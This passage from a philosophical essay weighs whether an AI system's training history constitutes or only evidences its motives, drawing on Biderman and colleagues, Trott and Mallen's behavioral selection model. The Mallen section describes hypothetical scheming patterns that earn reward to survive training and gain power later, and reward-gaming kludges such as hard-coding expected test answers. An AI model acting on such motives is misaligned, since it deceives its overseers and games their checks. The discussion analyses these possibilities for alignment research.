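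Saphra concedes that not every claim about a network requires looking at its training. She says ancient people thought it was obvious that eyes were for seeing, hearts for pumping blood and brains for cooling. The last example shows that a purpose can seem obvious and be wrong, but people could correct that mistake by studying living brains, without knowing how brains evolved.

Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers ask why a model gave a certain answer instead of why it developed that behaviour. An account of how training works could apply to every model a procedure produces, while an analysis of one set of weights may apply only to that set. This is perhaps the best reason for a dispositionalist to care about history. Engineers about to train another corridor agent have no weights to examine yet, so their best guide to the result is what they know about earlier training runs.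 Biderman and colleagues want researchers to predict such results, intervene while training is going wrong and eventually design training that reliably produces the behaviour they want.

Their paper also describes a question that can't be answered from the finished weights alone. When researchers try to identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour, they may be asking what would usually happen if engineers trained again without those examples, or how each example affected this particular model. The answers can differ, partly because later examples tend to have more influence. For the corridor agent, the second question is which corridors actually strengthened its habit of walking to lamps, and answering it requires the training record. But a dispositionalist can accept all this and say that the record explains how the agent came to aim at lamps.

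Trott, who recommends Biderman and colleagues' paper, comes closer to a constitutive claim by suggesting that we treat training as central to the kind of thing a language model is. This resembles Millikan's and Papineau's arguments about natural kinds and faces the same difficulty, because networks can belong to one kind through shared training and still pursue different things. The BERT networks might be an example if they pursued anything. But Trott calls causal history an "epistemic criterion", meaning that researchers should use it to assess explanations of these models, and recommends pluralism about which explanations to seek.

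### Predicting motives from what training favours

Alex Mallen's behavioral selection model, which appeared online in December 2025, applies selection directly to AI systems' motives, so it doesn't have to be extended from representation to aims. In a follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen starts from "cognitive patterns", the parts of a system's thinking that drive its actions. Under the model, one should expect a trained system to have the patterns that led it to act during training in ways that caused training to keep them. Those patterns then still have influence when people use the system.

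A pattern that pursues reward for its own sake would do well in training. So would a scheming pattern, which earns reward in order to survive training and gain power later. Mallen also describes "kludges", collections of narrower aims, such as pleasing the user or hard-coding expected test answers, that together happen to earn a high reward. The best versions of these patterns behave the same way in training but may behave very differently afterwards. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to obtain reward, while a kludge probably wouldn't try strategies unlike any it had used before.

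Bayes' rule shows how far selection can narrow the possibilities. For two patterns $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{kept})}{P(B\mid\text{kept})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid A)}{P(\text{kept}\mid B)}$$

Suppose that before training a kludge seems three times as likely as a scheming pattern. If training would keep either of them with the same probability, the kludge is still three times as likely afterwards. If training would keep a third pattern only a hundredth as often, its odds relative to each of them fall by a factor of 100. So knowing what training selected for is good evidence against motives that would have earned little reward, but it can't distinguish between motives that would have earned the same. That requires other evidence, such as which patterns a network's starting weights make easy to learn.

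In Mallen's model, selection history is only evidence of a system's motive. If history constituted the motive, a reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge that training kept for the same behaviour would all have the same motive. Mallen treats them as having different motives because they would act differently later. An etiologist could reply that the three have the same function and differ only in how they perform it, but would then be giving up the claim that the function is what the system wants.

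Mallen thinks the model is most useful for predictions over the short to medium term and lists several things it leaves out. Much of what people want comes from culture, and what evolution selected for doesn't directly explain it. Mallen expects something similar of AI systems once they can work together coherently for long periods. A system might also change its motives by reflecting on them, and Mallen allows that this could be the main influence on what AI systems want. In that case, even a perfect record of what training selected for could be poor evidence about a system's motives after long use.
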